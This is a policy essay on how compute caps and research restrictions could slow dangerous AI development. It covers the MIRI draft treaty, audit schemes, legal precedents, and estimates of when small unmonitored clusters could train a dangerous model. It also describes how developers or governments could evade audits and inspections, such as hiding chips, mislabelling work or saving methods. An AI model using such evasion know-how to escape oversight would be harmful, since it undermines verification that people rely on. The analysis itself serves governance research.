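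Barnett argues in *The Closing Window* that governments would probably need to restrict some research, as well as training, if they wanted to restrain AI for more than a few months. Barnett also classifies algorithmic progress as almost impossible to reverse. A government that has lost track of AI chips can still look for them, but it can't make researchers forget a better training method. Restrictions would therefore have to start before researchers make the discoveries that governments most want to prevent.

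Scher and colleagues call restricting research "normally a bad idea" but think a halt can't work without it. They worry about steady gains and occasional jumps in efficiency, and also about alternatives to deep learning, the method used to train the large neural networks behind today's leading models. A different approach might need far less compute, and a cap designed for deep learning might not restrict it at all.

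How much a government needs these restrictions depends on how fast algorithms would improve under a cap. If progress slowed to the 1.9x a year Forethought estimated for training at a constant scale, the cap in the example would stay effective for about 18 years. At the 20x a year Scher estimated for catch-up progress, it would stay effective for less than four.

A compute cap would still be needed if research were restricted. Forethought takes the importance of scale as moderate evidence that limiting algorithmic progress without limiting compute would be ineffective, since existing methods bring larger efficiency gains in larger training runs.

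### What the MIRI draft would forbid

The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would restrict research that advances AI towards superintelligence, such as work on better algorithms for training general-purpose models. It would also restrict research that makes the treaty harder to verify, such as work on spreading a training run across many small clusters, which inspectors might not be watching.

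The restrictions would begin with certain kinds of machine-learning research, and could expand to other approaches that seemed likely to lead to superintelligence. The technical body in charge of the compute thresholds would coordinate the restrictions, and member countries would put them into their own laws. Safe uses of AI for a particular purpose, such as self-driving cars, would be exempt. Scher and colleagues hope to cause negligible damage outside AI, but accept that the restrictions may have to be fairly broad within it.

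Google researchers introduced the transformer in 2017 as a better way to translate between languages. An exemption for narrow, apparently harmless applications would probably have protected this work, which did more than any other invention to make today's general models possible. The training runs in the original paper were also far too small to need approval under the draft. A treaty could have kept the transformer out of large training runs, but to prevent its discovery, officials would have had to forbid translation research that nobody had reason to fear.

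The draft's list of approved techniques for runs above 10^22 FLOP deals with part of this problem and helps enforce the research rules. If inspectors found an unapproved method in a declared run, Scher and colleagues would treat it as evidence that someone had done forbidden research. But a company that had discovered such a method could avoid detection by saving it until the treaty collapsed.

### How would inspectors check?

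Inspectors can count chips, but much of the work of finding a better algorithm leaves little physical trace. Under the draft, governments would therefore rely mainly on interviewing researchers about their work, protecting whistleblowers and using their intelligence agencies to look for hidden projects. Scher and colleagues think this is feasible because probably only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to contribute to such research.

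Barnett sees another advantage in the small number of leading researchers. A government that recruited them into a secret programme would have trouble hiding their disappearance from public work. Watching for such disappearances seems a good way to detect a large programme staffed by well-known people. It would be worse at detecting a discovery by an unknown graduate student, and Barnett's 2025 study found that many past innovations needed little compute.

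Researchers could also move to a country that refuses to cooperate. Under the MIRI draft, members could pressure that country with sanctions and visa bans. A country that restricted research on its own would have a harder time, since its researchers could take jobs with a foreign competitor.

Secret government programmes are a more difficult problem. A country may refuse to let foreign inspectors into its classified research, just as it may keep them out of its military data centres. Barnett points out that such a refusal is a problem even if the country has no secret AI programme, because its rivals need evidence that there isn't one. Barnett cites the START treaties, under which the United States and the Soviet Union allowed monitoring of their nuclear sites despite deep mistrust, as a hopeful precedent for intrusive inspections in general. But the START inspectors were checking missiles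 and bombers, which are large and countable, and didn't have to show that no one was working on a better design.

Interviews would matter much less if AI systems did the research. A handful of people could then supervise work that used to take thousands, and inspectors would have to monitor the chips running those systems. Scher and colleagues want the halt to begin before AI reaches that point. AI companies are already trying to automate their research, so interviews may be enough for only a short time.

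### Limiting the compute that researchers use

A government could avoid judging individual ideas by limiting the resources available for finding them. Larsen and Dean's proposed 15% cap on compute for capabilities research works this way.

Each company would log every job on its chips, including who ran it and what code and data it used. AI systems and human reviewers would then sort the jobs by whether they could improve AI capabilities. Larsen and Dean suggest publishing the totals every two weeks, along with descriptions of perhaps 30 randomly chosen projects that the company had classed as unrelated to capabilities. An independent auditor would check the report. In their example, capabilities work falls from 66% of a company's compute to 20%, while the share used to serve customers rises from 19% to 51%.

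Larsen and Dean define capabilities work mainly as experiments to improve algorithms and data, but they also include safety research that makes models more capable as a side effect. They admit that the category is hard to define and has many borderline cases. But misclassifying an experiment does less harm under a cap than under a ban, because the researcher can still run it if the company has room under the cap.

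Companies could cheat, for example by labelling capabilities work as something else or running it on chips outside the audit. Larsen and Dean think that stronger checks could limit the error to about 6%, even if companies tried hard to mislead the auditors. If that means 6% of a company's total compute, a company reporting the permitted 15% could be using 21%, which is two fifths more than the rule allows.

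A limit on the share of compute also loosens as companies buy more chips. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic's spending on compute is growing about 4x a year. At that rate, 15% of next year's compute would equal 60% of this year's, close to what the company in the example used for capabilities work before the cap. So the percentage would have to keep falling, or the rule would have to set an absolute limit. Larsen and Dean see the rule as a way to gain a year to agree on something more durable.

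The audits might be useful even if governments chose a different rule. Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, argues that nearly every limit on the inputs to AI research depends on such audits, including limits that don't mention compute. Otherwise, a company could follow the rule on the chips auditors could see and break it on the rest.

Under an earlier proposal, no one would have to decide which research counts as safety work. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) suggests that companies might have to use at least 70% of their compute to serve customers and 25% for safety research, leaving 5% for everything else. They would have to publish nearly all the code and results from the safety share, so a company that used it to look for more efficient algorithms would have to give any discoveries to its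 competitors. This would remove much of the reason to cheat, but any efficiency gains from the safety share would weaken the training cap for everyone.

The same proposal would let companies use AI models for research only if those models had finished training some time earlier, perhaps nine months. This would slow the search for better algorithms without restricting what human researchers study.

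Governments could also try to limit the rate of algorithmic progress. Larsen and colleagues want to combine OpenAI's proposed limit on pretraining loss with a limit on improvements in pretraining algorithms, and have published a version of that rule separately. Governments could measure such improvements by having each company train a model of a fixed size every few months and show how far the loss had fallen. If it fell faster than the rule allowed, the company would have to stop using some of its new methods. But a company could pass the test by leaving out its best methods, so auditors would need to see its code and check that researchers weren't saving better methods for later.

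### Publishing the discoveries instead

The same forecasting group, the AI Futures Project, describes its most ambitious plan, "Plan A", in *AI 2040*. In this scenario, the United States and China agree in 2029 not to race to superintelligence and delay it until 2040. All AI research becomes public, including algorithms, and dozens of companies catch up with the leaders, but the finished models' parameters stay secret.

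Under Plan A, governments still ban algorithmic research directions they consider too dangerous, and steer companies towards improving their models mainly with more training compute. Publication makes those limits easier to enforce, because competitors and independent researchers can see what each company is doing. It also reduces the incentive to find a better algorithm, since rivals can copy it as soon as it works.

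Cotra (2026) argues in *Total research transparency would be nice* that if AI companies made all their research public, regulators wouldn't have to define every borderline case in advance, because outside experts could point out when a company was breaking the spirit of a rule. The argument draws on METR's experience assessing risks at several AI companies. METR had to show that each question was closely related to the danger it was investigating, which ruled out open questions such as how a company trained its models, and companies could redact the answers they did give.

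Cotra acknowledges that companies would lose extremely valuable trade secrets and that the United States would give up much of its lead over China. She expects that governments will probably have to settle for a weaker system based on outside auditors.

For a compute cap, the more serious drawback is that every published improvement would also reach people trying to evade the cap. Plan A's rough guess is that about 67% of algorithmic progress would leak under full transparency, compared with 14% if researchers had to live and work inside sealed data centres. Plan A accepts the extra leakage because it treats bad regulation as a greater danger than secret projects. To limit the damage, it would encourage improvements that are hard to copy, such as large collections of reinforcement-learning environments or methods that work only with a lot of compute. Someone training in secret on a small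 cluster would gain little from either.

Publication probably wouldn't remove most of the incentive to find better algorithms. The company that made a discovery would still be the first to understand it and could build a product before others caught up. The 3x estimate of algorithmic progress also comes from 2012 to 2023, when AI researchers published much of their best work, so openness doesn't stop progress by itself. Plan A would have to rely mainly on its bans and its limits on the pace of development to slow algorithmic progress.

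Some people who want a longer halt would instead forbid researchers from sharing new methods. Each company would have to rediscover what others already knew, which would probably slow the whole field. But if the American and Chinese governments both learned of a very efficient method and kept it from everyone else, either could use it without the other knowing. Secrecy would also make it harder for the public to judge whether the restrictions were justified.

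### What would be lost?

Better algorithms make AI cheaper to use as well as to train. Gundlach and colleagues estimated that they cut the price of reaching a given benchmark score by a factor of about three each year. If those improvements stopped, the same score would cost about 27 times as much after three years as it would if they had continued at that rate. People who couldn't afford the higher price would lose the most, including many in poorer countries.

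A government could reduce this downside by exempting methods that only make existing models cheaper to run. The exemption would be worth having, but it would weaken the restrictions. In reinforcement learning, developers run a model many times on each task, so if each run takes less compute, they can train more on the same chips. They could also run more copies of an AI system that does research.

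Lost energy savings are easier to replace. A government could let companies design chips that use less electricity per operation, because such chips don't change how many operations a training run needs.

Restrictions would badly affect university researchers, many of whom work on efficiency because they can't afford large training runs. Exempting small experiments would protect most of their work, but also much of the research that weakens a cap, because people often discover better methods in small models. A narrower exemption could cover methods for specialised models, such as those that predict protein shapes, provided nobody applied the methods to general-purpose models.

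Safety research is harder to separate. Researchers trying to understand how a model works may discover how to improve it, and a safer way to train models may also turn out to be more efficient. Under the 15% cap, such projects would compete for compute with ordinary capabilities work, and a cruder ban could stop them.

In other cases, restrictions on efficiency could help safety. Lifland and colleagues would like companies to agree to use safer algorithms even if they were ten times less efficient. A company that did this alone would fall behind, but a rule that also applied to its competitors would remove that disadvantage. Such a rule would be a better use of restrictions than a ban aimed only at slowing progress.

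### Who decides what is too dangerous?

In the AI Futures Project's scenario, a Chinese company makes progress in 2031 on continual learning, which would let an AI system keep learning new skills on the job. Deciding whether to restrict this research is difficult. Its economic value could be enormous, but the scenario's safety assessments depend on studying a model before its release, and they would be much less informative if the model could acquire new abilities afterwards.

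The critique *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* objects that Plan A has no procedure for settling such disputes. This is a serious gap, because the two governments could disagree for reasons unrelated to safety. If one country's companies were ahead in continual learning, the other country's government would have an interest in calling continual learning dangerous.

If a treaty required unanimous agreement to ban a method, the country that was ahead could veto the ban and keep using it. If it instead required unanimity to allow one, either country could block a useful invention. The MIRI draft's approved list is closer to the second approach, at least for runs above 10^22 FLOP. That makes sense if the treaty's supporters would rather lose a harmless method than permit a dangerous one, but it would give the officials who controlled the list a great deal of power.

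The AI policy researcher Séb Krier criticises Plan A for letting "a cadre of elites" decide which research is permissible. *Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A* accepts that American and Chinese regulators would ban especially dangerous research directions, but replies that the evidence for each ban would be public, so anyone could check whether the ban was reasonable.

That is a fair reply for Plan A, but it wouldn't work for a system that kept dangerous methods secret. The best evidence that a method is dangerous is often a description of the method and what it can do. Officials would have to ask the public to trust them, or show the evidence only to a few experts with security clearances.

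Scher and colleagues acknowledge that a government could also misuse the power to track researchers. They argue the alternative is worse, because if a private company built a superintelligence that obeyed its owners, one to ten people might control the most powerful technology in the world. They suggest defining the new powers narrowly, putting several countries in control of them and making their use transparent. Their argument depends heavily on how likely superintelligence is without a treaty, since someone who doubts it is coming would see a definite loss of freedom in return for protection from a speculative danger.

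### Nuclear secrets and gene splicing

Scher and colleagues mention American limits on publishing nuclear research as a precedent. Since the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, US law has treated information about designing nuclear weapons and producing the material for them as "restricted data" unless the government declassifies it. Lawyers call it "born secret" because, as the government interprets the law, the restrictions apply even to someone who works out a weapon design without seeing a government document.

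The government tested this power in 1979, when *The Progressive*, a political magazine, planned to publish an article by Howard Morland on how a hydrogen bomb works. Morland had worked out the design without access to classified documents. A federal judge blocked publication, but the government dropped the case about six months later, after a newspaper printed similar information. The magazine then published the article, and no higher court decided whether the law was constitutional.

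Nuclear secrecy shows that a democracy can restrict a field of knowledge for 80 years. The field still advanced, because American weapons designers kept improving their bombs in secret. A treaty on AI research would have to stop that secret work too. Nuclear secrecy was also easier to make effective because someone who knows how a bomb works still needs enriched uranium or plutonium to build one. Chips would play a similar role for AI, but a better algorithm reduces the number of chips needed.

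Biologists once paused some of their own research. In July 1974, Paul Berg and other leading scientists asked colleagues around the world to postpone certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms. The experiments included giving bacteria new kinds of antibiotic resistance and inserting DNA from viruses that cause tumours in animals. As far as anyone knows, researchers complied. In February 1975, scientists at a conference in Asilomar, California, agreed to resume most of the work under safety rules matched to the risk of each experiment.

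The request worked without police or inspectors, which suggests that researchers may accept restrictions proposed by their own leaders and limited to a short, specific list of experiments. But the pause lasted only about seven months, and the biologists expected to continue once they had suitable laboratories. Little money was at stake, since Genentech, one of the first companies to use the technique commercially, wasn't founded until 1976. AI companies would give up far more, for much longer, and without knowing what would let them start again.

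### Could the United States ban publication?

The closest legal precedent for AI algorithms is probably encryption, which also consists of mathematics and code. In the early 1990s, the US government classed strong encryption software as a munition, and publishing it on the internet could require an export licence. Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at Berkeley, sued after the State Department told him he would need a licence to publish an encryption program he had written.

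In 1999, a panel of the federal appeals court for the western states ruled that the licensing system violated the First Amendment's protection of free speech. The court then withdrew the ruling to rehear the case with more judges, but the government relaxed the rules before the rehearing. In 2000, a different federal appeals court held in *Junger v. Daley* that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. It added that what the code can do also matters in deciding whether the government may regulate it.

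The rules were also hard to enforce. They didn't apply to printed books, so supporters of the encryption program PGP published its source code as a book, took it abroad and scanned it back into a computer. A short description of a better training method would be even easier to pass on.

A ban on publishing AI algorithms would face a further obstacle in American courts, which are especially hostile to prior restraints, or restrictions that block publication in advance. In 1971, the Supreme Court refused to stop newspapers from publishing the Pentagon Papers, a classified history of the Vietnam War, because the government hadn't met the heavy burden of justifying such an order. To defend a ban on AI papers, the government would probably have to show that publication threatened grave harm. That would be difficult for a paper on making training 20% more efficient, even if a hundred such papers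 together made a compute cap useless.

A treaty wouldn't remove this constitutional obstacle. In *Reid v. Covert* (1957), the Supreme Court's leading opinion held that an agreement with another country can't free the government from the Constitution's limits.

The government could more easily restrict help for particular organisations. In *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), the Supreme Court upheld a law against giving expert advice to foreign terrorist groups, even about peaceful activities, but stressed that people could still speak independently. For similar reasons, courts might uphold a law against advising a secret AI programme abroad. The government can also enforce secrecy agreements. In *Snepp v. United States* (1980), the Supreme Court enforced one against a former CIA officer who had published a book without the agency's approval. If only a few thousand researchers matter,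 the government could offer many of them jobs or funding if they sign similar agreements, though they could refuse.

Limits on training runs would be legally safer than limits on publishing, because they regulate what people do with computers and not what they say. In 2001, a federal appeals court upheld an order against posting a program that broke the copy protection on DVDs, because the law was aimed at what the program did. A cap on research compute or a list of approved methods for large runs would be easier to defend than that order, since neither would stop anyone from publishing code. But if a law banned a small experiment only because of what researchers might learn from it, they could argue that the government was suppressing ideas. The Supreme Court has never settled whether the First Amendment protects a right to do research.

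Congress would probably have to let researchers publish most of what they discovered and restrict how companies used it. Lawful developers would then get more efficient only as fast as the rules allowed, but anyone training in secret could use the published methods immediately.

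## How low can a cap go before it cannot be enforced?

Lowering a cap offsets better algorithms only while authorities can find the hardware that a dangerous training run needs. Once a small, unregistered cluster can train a dangerous model, a lower cap will still restrain companies that obey the law, but it won't stop people who are willing to break it.

In *The Closing Window*, Barnett sets out two conditions for an effective cap. Training a dangerous model must require a large, monitored cluster, and models that developers can train below the cap must not be dangerous. Better algorithms threaten both conditions. If developers become able to train a dangerous model below the cap, the government can lower the cap. If they become able to train one on an unmonitored cluster, the government has to start monitoring smaller clusters too. Barnett thinks this monitoring would probably become infeasible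 eventually, for example if a single consumer graphics card could train a dangerous model.

### What size of cluster can authorities find?

To enforce a cap, authorities have to monitor known data centres, make sure that new chips go there, and find any chips elsewhere. *How to Catch a GPU* concludes that, as the cap falls, finding undeclared chips would become impractical before the other two tasks did. Monitoring a known data centre would get more expensive but remain possible. Governments can track new chips from the factory because a handful of companies make nearly all advanced AI chips. But to find undeclared chips under a lower cap, authorities would have to look for smaller data centres, which look more like ordinary buildings, and there would be more buildings to check.

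Satellite images reliably reveal data centres that draw more than about 10 megawatts, enough to run 10,000 H100 chips, but smaller ones are much harder to identify. The 10-megawatt figure comes from a single analysis of public images, and intelligence agencies may do better. Scher and colleagues expect data centres with 10,000 chips to be relatively easy to find. They are unsure about those with 1,000 and think finding fewer than 100 chips could be quite difficult.

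Even so, their draft treaty would require monitoring of any cluster with more computing capacity than 16 H100s. For the smaller clusters, they rely on each government to search its own territory. A government can check sales records, interview people who build data centres and require owners to declare their chips.

The lowest enforceable cap therefore depends on whether a country's government cooperates. If it doesn't, other countries may struggle to find anything smaller than 10,000 H100s. That many chips running for a year at 40% of their maximum speed perform about 1.25 × 10^26 FLOP, more than it took to train most of the Claude models released in 2026.

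### When would a dangerous run fit on 16 chips?

An H100 can perform up to 989 trillion 16-bit operations a second. At 40% utilisation, it performs about 1.25 × 10^22 FLOP in a year, and 16 of them perform about 2 × 10^23. If a dangerous model needs *R* FLOP today and algorithmic efficiency improves by a factor of *g* each year, the run comes within a year's work for those 16 chips after:

**years = ln(R / (2 × 10^23)) / ln(g)**

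Nobody knows how much compute a dangerous model would need. Suppose it is 10^26 FLOP. The table shows how long it would be before clusters of different sizes could train such a model in one year.

| Cluster | FLOP in a year | At 3x a year | At 6x a year | At 10x a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 H100s | 1.25 × 10^26 | Already possible | Already possible | Already possible |
| 1,000 H100s | 1.25 × 10^25 | 1.9 years | 1.2 years | 0.9 years |
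| 100 H100s | 1.25 × 10^24 | 4.0 years | 2.4 years | 1.9 years |
| 16 H100s | 2 × 10^23 | 5.7 years | 3.5 years | 2.7 years |
| One H100 | 1.25 × 10^22 | 8.2 years | 5.0 years | 3.9 years |

The assumptions about the chips matter less than the rate of algorithmic progress. Scher and colleagues assume 8-bit arithmetic and 50% utilisation, which lets 16 H100s do about 2.5 times as much computation and shortens the 3.5 years to 3.0. They also mention lowering the limit on unmonitored clusters to 8 H100s, but that would add less than five months if efficiency improves 6x a year. Slowing algorithmic progress to 2x a year would give authorities nine years instead of 3.5.

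If someone else has already built the dangerous model, the faster catch-up rate is more relevant. At 16x a year, Scher's median estimate, 16 H100s would be enough for the run after 2.2 years. The time would be shorter for anyone who started from a capable public model instead of training a new one, or if researchers made it practical to split a run between distant clusters.

Other factors would lengthen it. Some of the best algorithms save less compute in small runs, so a small cluster wouldn't get their full benefit. Memory is also a constraint, because the draft treaty limits an unmonitored cluster to 1,280 gigabytes, and storing DeepSeek-V4-Pro's parameters as 16-bit numbers would take 3,200 gigabytes. The dangerous model would therefore have to be much smaller than V4-Pro, as well as taking less compute to train.

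Hardware is also getting cheaper. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* cites an estimate that each year a dollar buys about 1.3 times as much computing power as it did the year before. At that rate, the same capacity would cost about $200,000 after 3.5 years and $110,000 after 5.7. Authorities would then have many more potential buyers to watch.

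### Is there a limit to efficiency?

These calculations assume that algorithms keep improving until the run fits on the cluster. The human brain offers some evidence of how much they could improve. *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes* (Carlsmith, 2020) estimated that 10^15 FLOP/s is probably enough to match the brain's abilities, given the right software. Thirty years is about 10^9 seconds, so a person's learning up to the age of 30 would take about 10^24 FLOP. Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025) uses the same figure for a human lifetime of learning.

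If a dangerous model could never take less than 10^24 FLOP to train, 16 H100s would need at least about five years, but this estimate of the minimum is very uncertain. Carlsmith starts with the brain's 10^14 to 10^15 synapses, or connections between neurons. If each neuron fires between once every ten seconds and once a second, about 10^13 to 10^15 signals cross synapses every second. Allowing 1 to 100 FLOP for each signal gives 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s, or 10^22 to 10^26 FLOP over 30 years. Training on 16 H100s would take 18 days at the low end of that range and 500 years at the high end.

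Carlsmith estimated how much computing power would be enough to run a system as capable as the brain, though less might also be enough. The 10^24 figure is relevant to training such a system only if an AI system can learn as efficiently as a person does.

Evolution prepared the human brain to learn before birth, which is one reason to doubt that an AI could be trained with as little compute as a brain uses to learn in a lifetime. But the human genome holds less than a gigabyte of information, and only part of it concerns the brain, so evolution can't have stored much knowledge there. It may have found an excellent learning method that would take researchers a long time to discover. But a training cap usually doesn't count the compute spent on finding a method, so once researchers had found this one, each run that used it could need little compute.

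Algorithms could also become more efficient than the brain. Forethought points out that people spend little of their lives in focused study and could learn from much better material. The brain also has biological constraints that software doesn't. Forethought estimates that better data and algorithms could reduce the compute needed by a further 4 to 10 orders of magnitude, to between 10^20 and 10^14 FLOP. At 40% utilisation, one H100 would take three days to perform 10^20 FLOP and a quarter of a second to perform 10^14. The lower figure is hard to believe, and Forethought calls its work a rough research note. But if a person's learning takes 10^24 FLOP, an AI system that was only five times as efficient could learn as much in a year on 16 H100s.

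The physical limits on computer chips don't help enforce a low cap, because they set a minimum energy per operation but don't limit how few operations a model needs. Forethought cites an estimate that the current type of chip could become about 200 times more energy-efficient. A cluster equivalent to 16 H100s, which draws around 16 kilowatts today, would then need about 80 watts, less than many desktop computers.

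### What do Anthropic's figures imply for a verified agreement?

Anthropic's disclosure that most of its 2026 models took less than 10^26 FLOP to train started a short debate on LessWrong. backslashN called it really bad news for international agreements that depend on monitoring compute. The AI Futures Project's Plan A, for example, would publish new algorithms on the assumption that governments were watching every cluster large enough to use them dangerously. backslashN thought unmonitored clusters might soon be large enough, or might be already, but hoped this was a misunderstanding. 2001zhaozhao concluded that secret projects would be easier than Plan A had assumed, so a pause couldn't last as long.

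Vladimir Nesov replied that this depends on how much compute the more dangerous capabilities need. Suppose Anthropic's Fable 5 took 3 × 10^26 FLOP, and the methods developed since are three times as efficient. Matching it would still take 10^26 FLOP, and matching the newer Fable 5.2 would take more. Nesov's figures are an outsider's guesses, including his estimate that the model Anthropic plans to start pretraining in January 2027 could use about 1.5 × 10^27 FLOP.

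Nesov is right that small clusters aren't yet a threat at 10^26 FLOP. Performing that much computation in a year takes about 8,000 H100s, and 16 H100s would need 500 years. But a cluster of 8,000 is already too small for satellites to detect reliably, so backslashN's worry seems justified for countries that refuse inspections.

Governments would have more time if a dangerous model needed more compute to train. If it needed 1.5 × 10^27 FLOP instead of 10^26, training it in a year would take about 120,000 H100s, which authorities could probably find. If algorithmic efficiency improved 6x a year, 16 chips would be enough after 5.0 years instead of 3.5. If it improved 10x a year, they would be enough after 3.9 years instead of 2.7.

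### Why governments may not get a warning

Once a dangerous model exists, a limit on training can't contain it. The parameters of the largest public models take up about a terabyte, which fits on a portable hard drive. *The Closing Window* estimates that training a frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips, but a few chips can run the finished model. Governments would then have to watch small clusters for people using the model as well as training new ones.

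Barnett defines "catastrophically dangerous" broadly, to include models that could substantially help to build a more harmful system and models that someone could modify to do so. A model might therefore count as dangerous while it still seemed harmless in ordinary use. Nobody can reliably predict a model's capabilities before training it, or say how many untracked chips would be too many. Barnett concludes that governments may recognise the point of no return only after passing it, and so should act early.

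That argument is strongest for measures that would do little harm if the danger turns out to be small. Barnett suggests registering existing chips and encouraging small customers to rent computing power from large data centres instead of buying their own chips. Both would make a later cap easier to enforce without stopping any training now. If efficiency improves 6x a year, each year of delay makes enforcement harder, because authorities eventually have to find clusters a sixth of the size.

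The uncertainty is a weaker argument for imposing a very low cap immediately. Nobody knows where the point of no return is, so the same reasoning could justify almost any restriction at any time. A government would still have to weigh the risk against the harm the cap would do to ordinary users.

### What would a very low cap catch?

Scher and colleagues set the level at which runs need approval at 10^22 FLOP partly because hobbyists are unlikely to reach it by accident, since doing so takes 16 H100s about a week at the speed they assume. A lower threshold would affect many more people. A cap of 10^21 FLOP would bar a university or startup from training a model on a single H100 for much more than a month. At 40% utilisation, one H100 could train the largest model in the original transformer paper in less than a day. A cap low enough to stop a day's work on one chip would therefore make much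 ordinary machine translation research illegal.

Many specialised models, such as those that recognise speech or examine medical scans, also fall between a cap at that level and the much higher caps in current proposals. The draft treaty's exemptions for safe uses would protect some of them, but as the cap fell, officials would have to consider more and more applications for models that previously needed no permission. Scher and colleagues also accept that their definition of AI may be too broad and needs refining to exclude obviously safe programs such as spellcheckers.

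Limits on hardware would affect people who don't train AI. The draft treaty doesn't distinguish AI chips from other advanced chips, because there is no clear boundary between them. Its monitoring rules would cover every supercomputer, including those that forecast the weather. These computers could keep running, but inspectors would have to check what they were doing.

The number of sites would also grow quickly. *How to Catch a GPU* cites an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centres worldwide that draw more than 10 megawatts. There are 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 megawatts, roughly the power 100 H100s need. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* suggests that governments could reduce the number by helping universities and startups move their chips into large data centres. The owners could still use the chips remotely.

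That wouldn't work for people with a powerful graphics card at home. Scher and colleagues expect that ordinary consumer computers would eventually become dangerous if algorithmic efficiency kept improving. They doubt that governments could monitor all of these computers, and they think it would be wrong to try because it would intrude on people's lives.

A government could stop lowering the cap at the smallest training run it can police. The 1963 treaty that banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water set a precedent by leaving underground tests legal because they were difficult to detect. That compromise was tolerable because a country that tested a bomb underground still needed scarce nuclear material to build more bombs. But if a dangerous AI model could be trained below the cap, anyone with enough ordinary chips could train it legally and then copy it at almost no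 cost.
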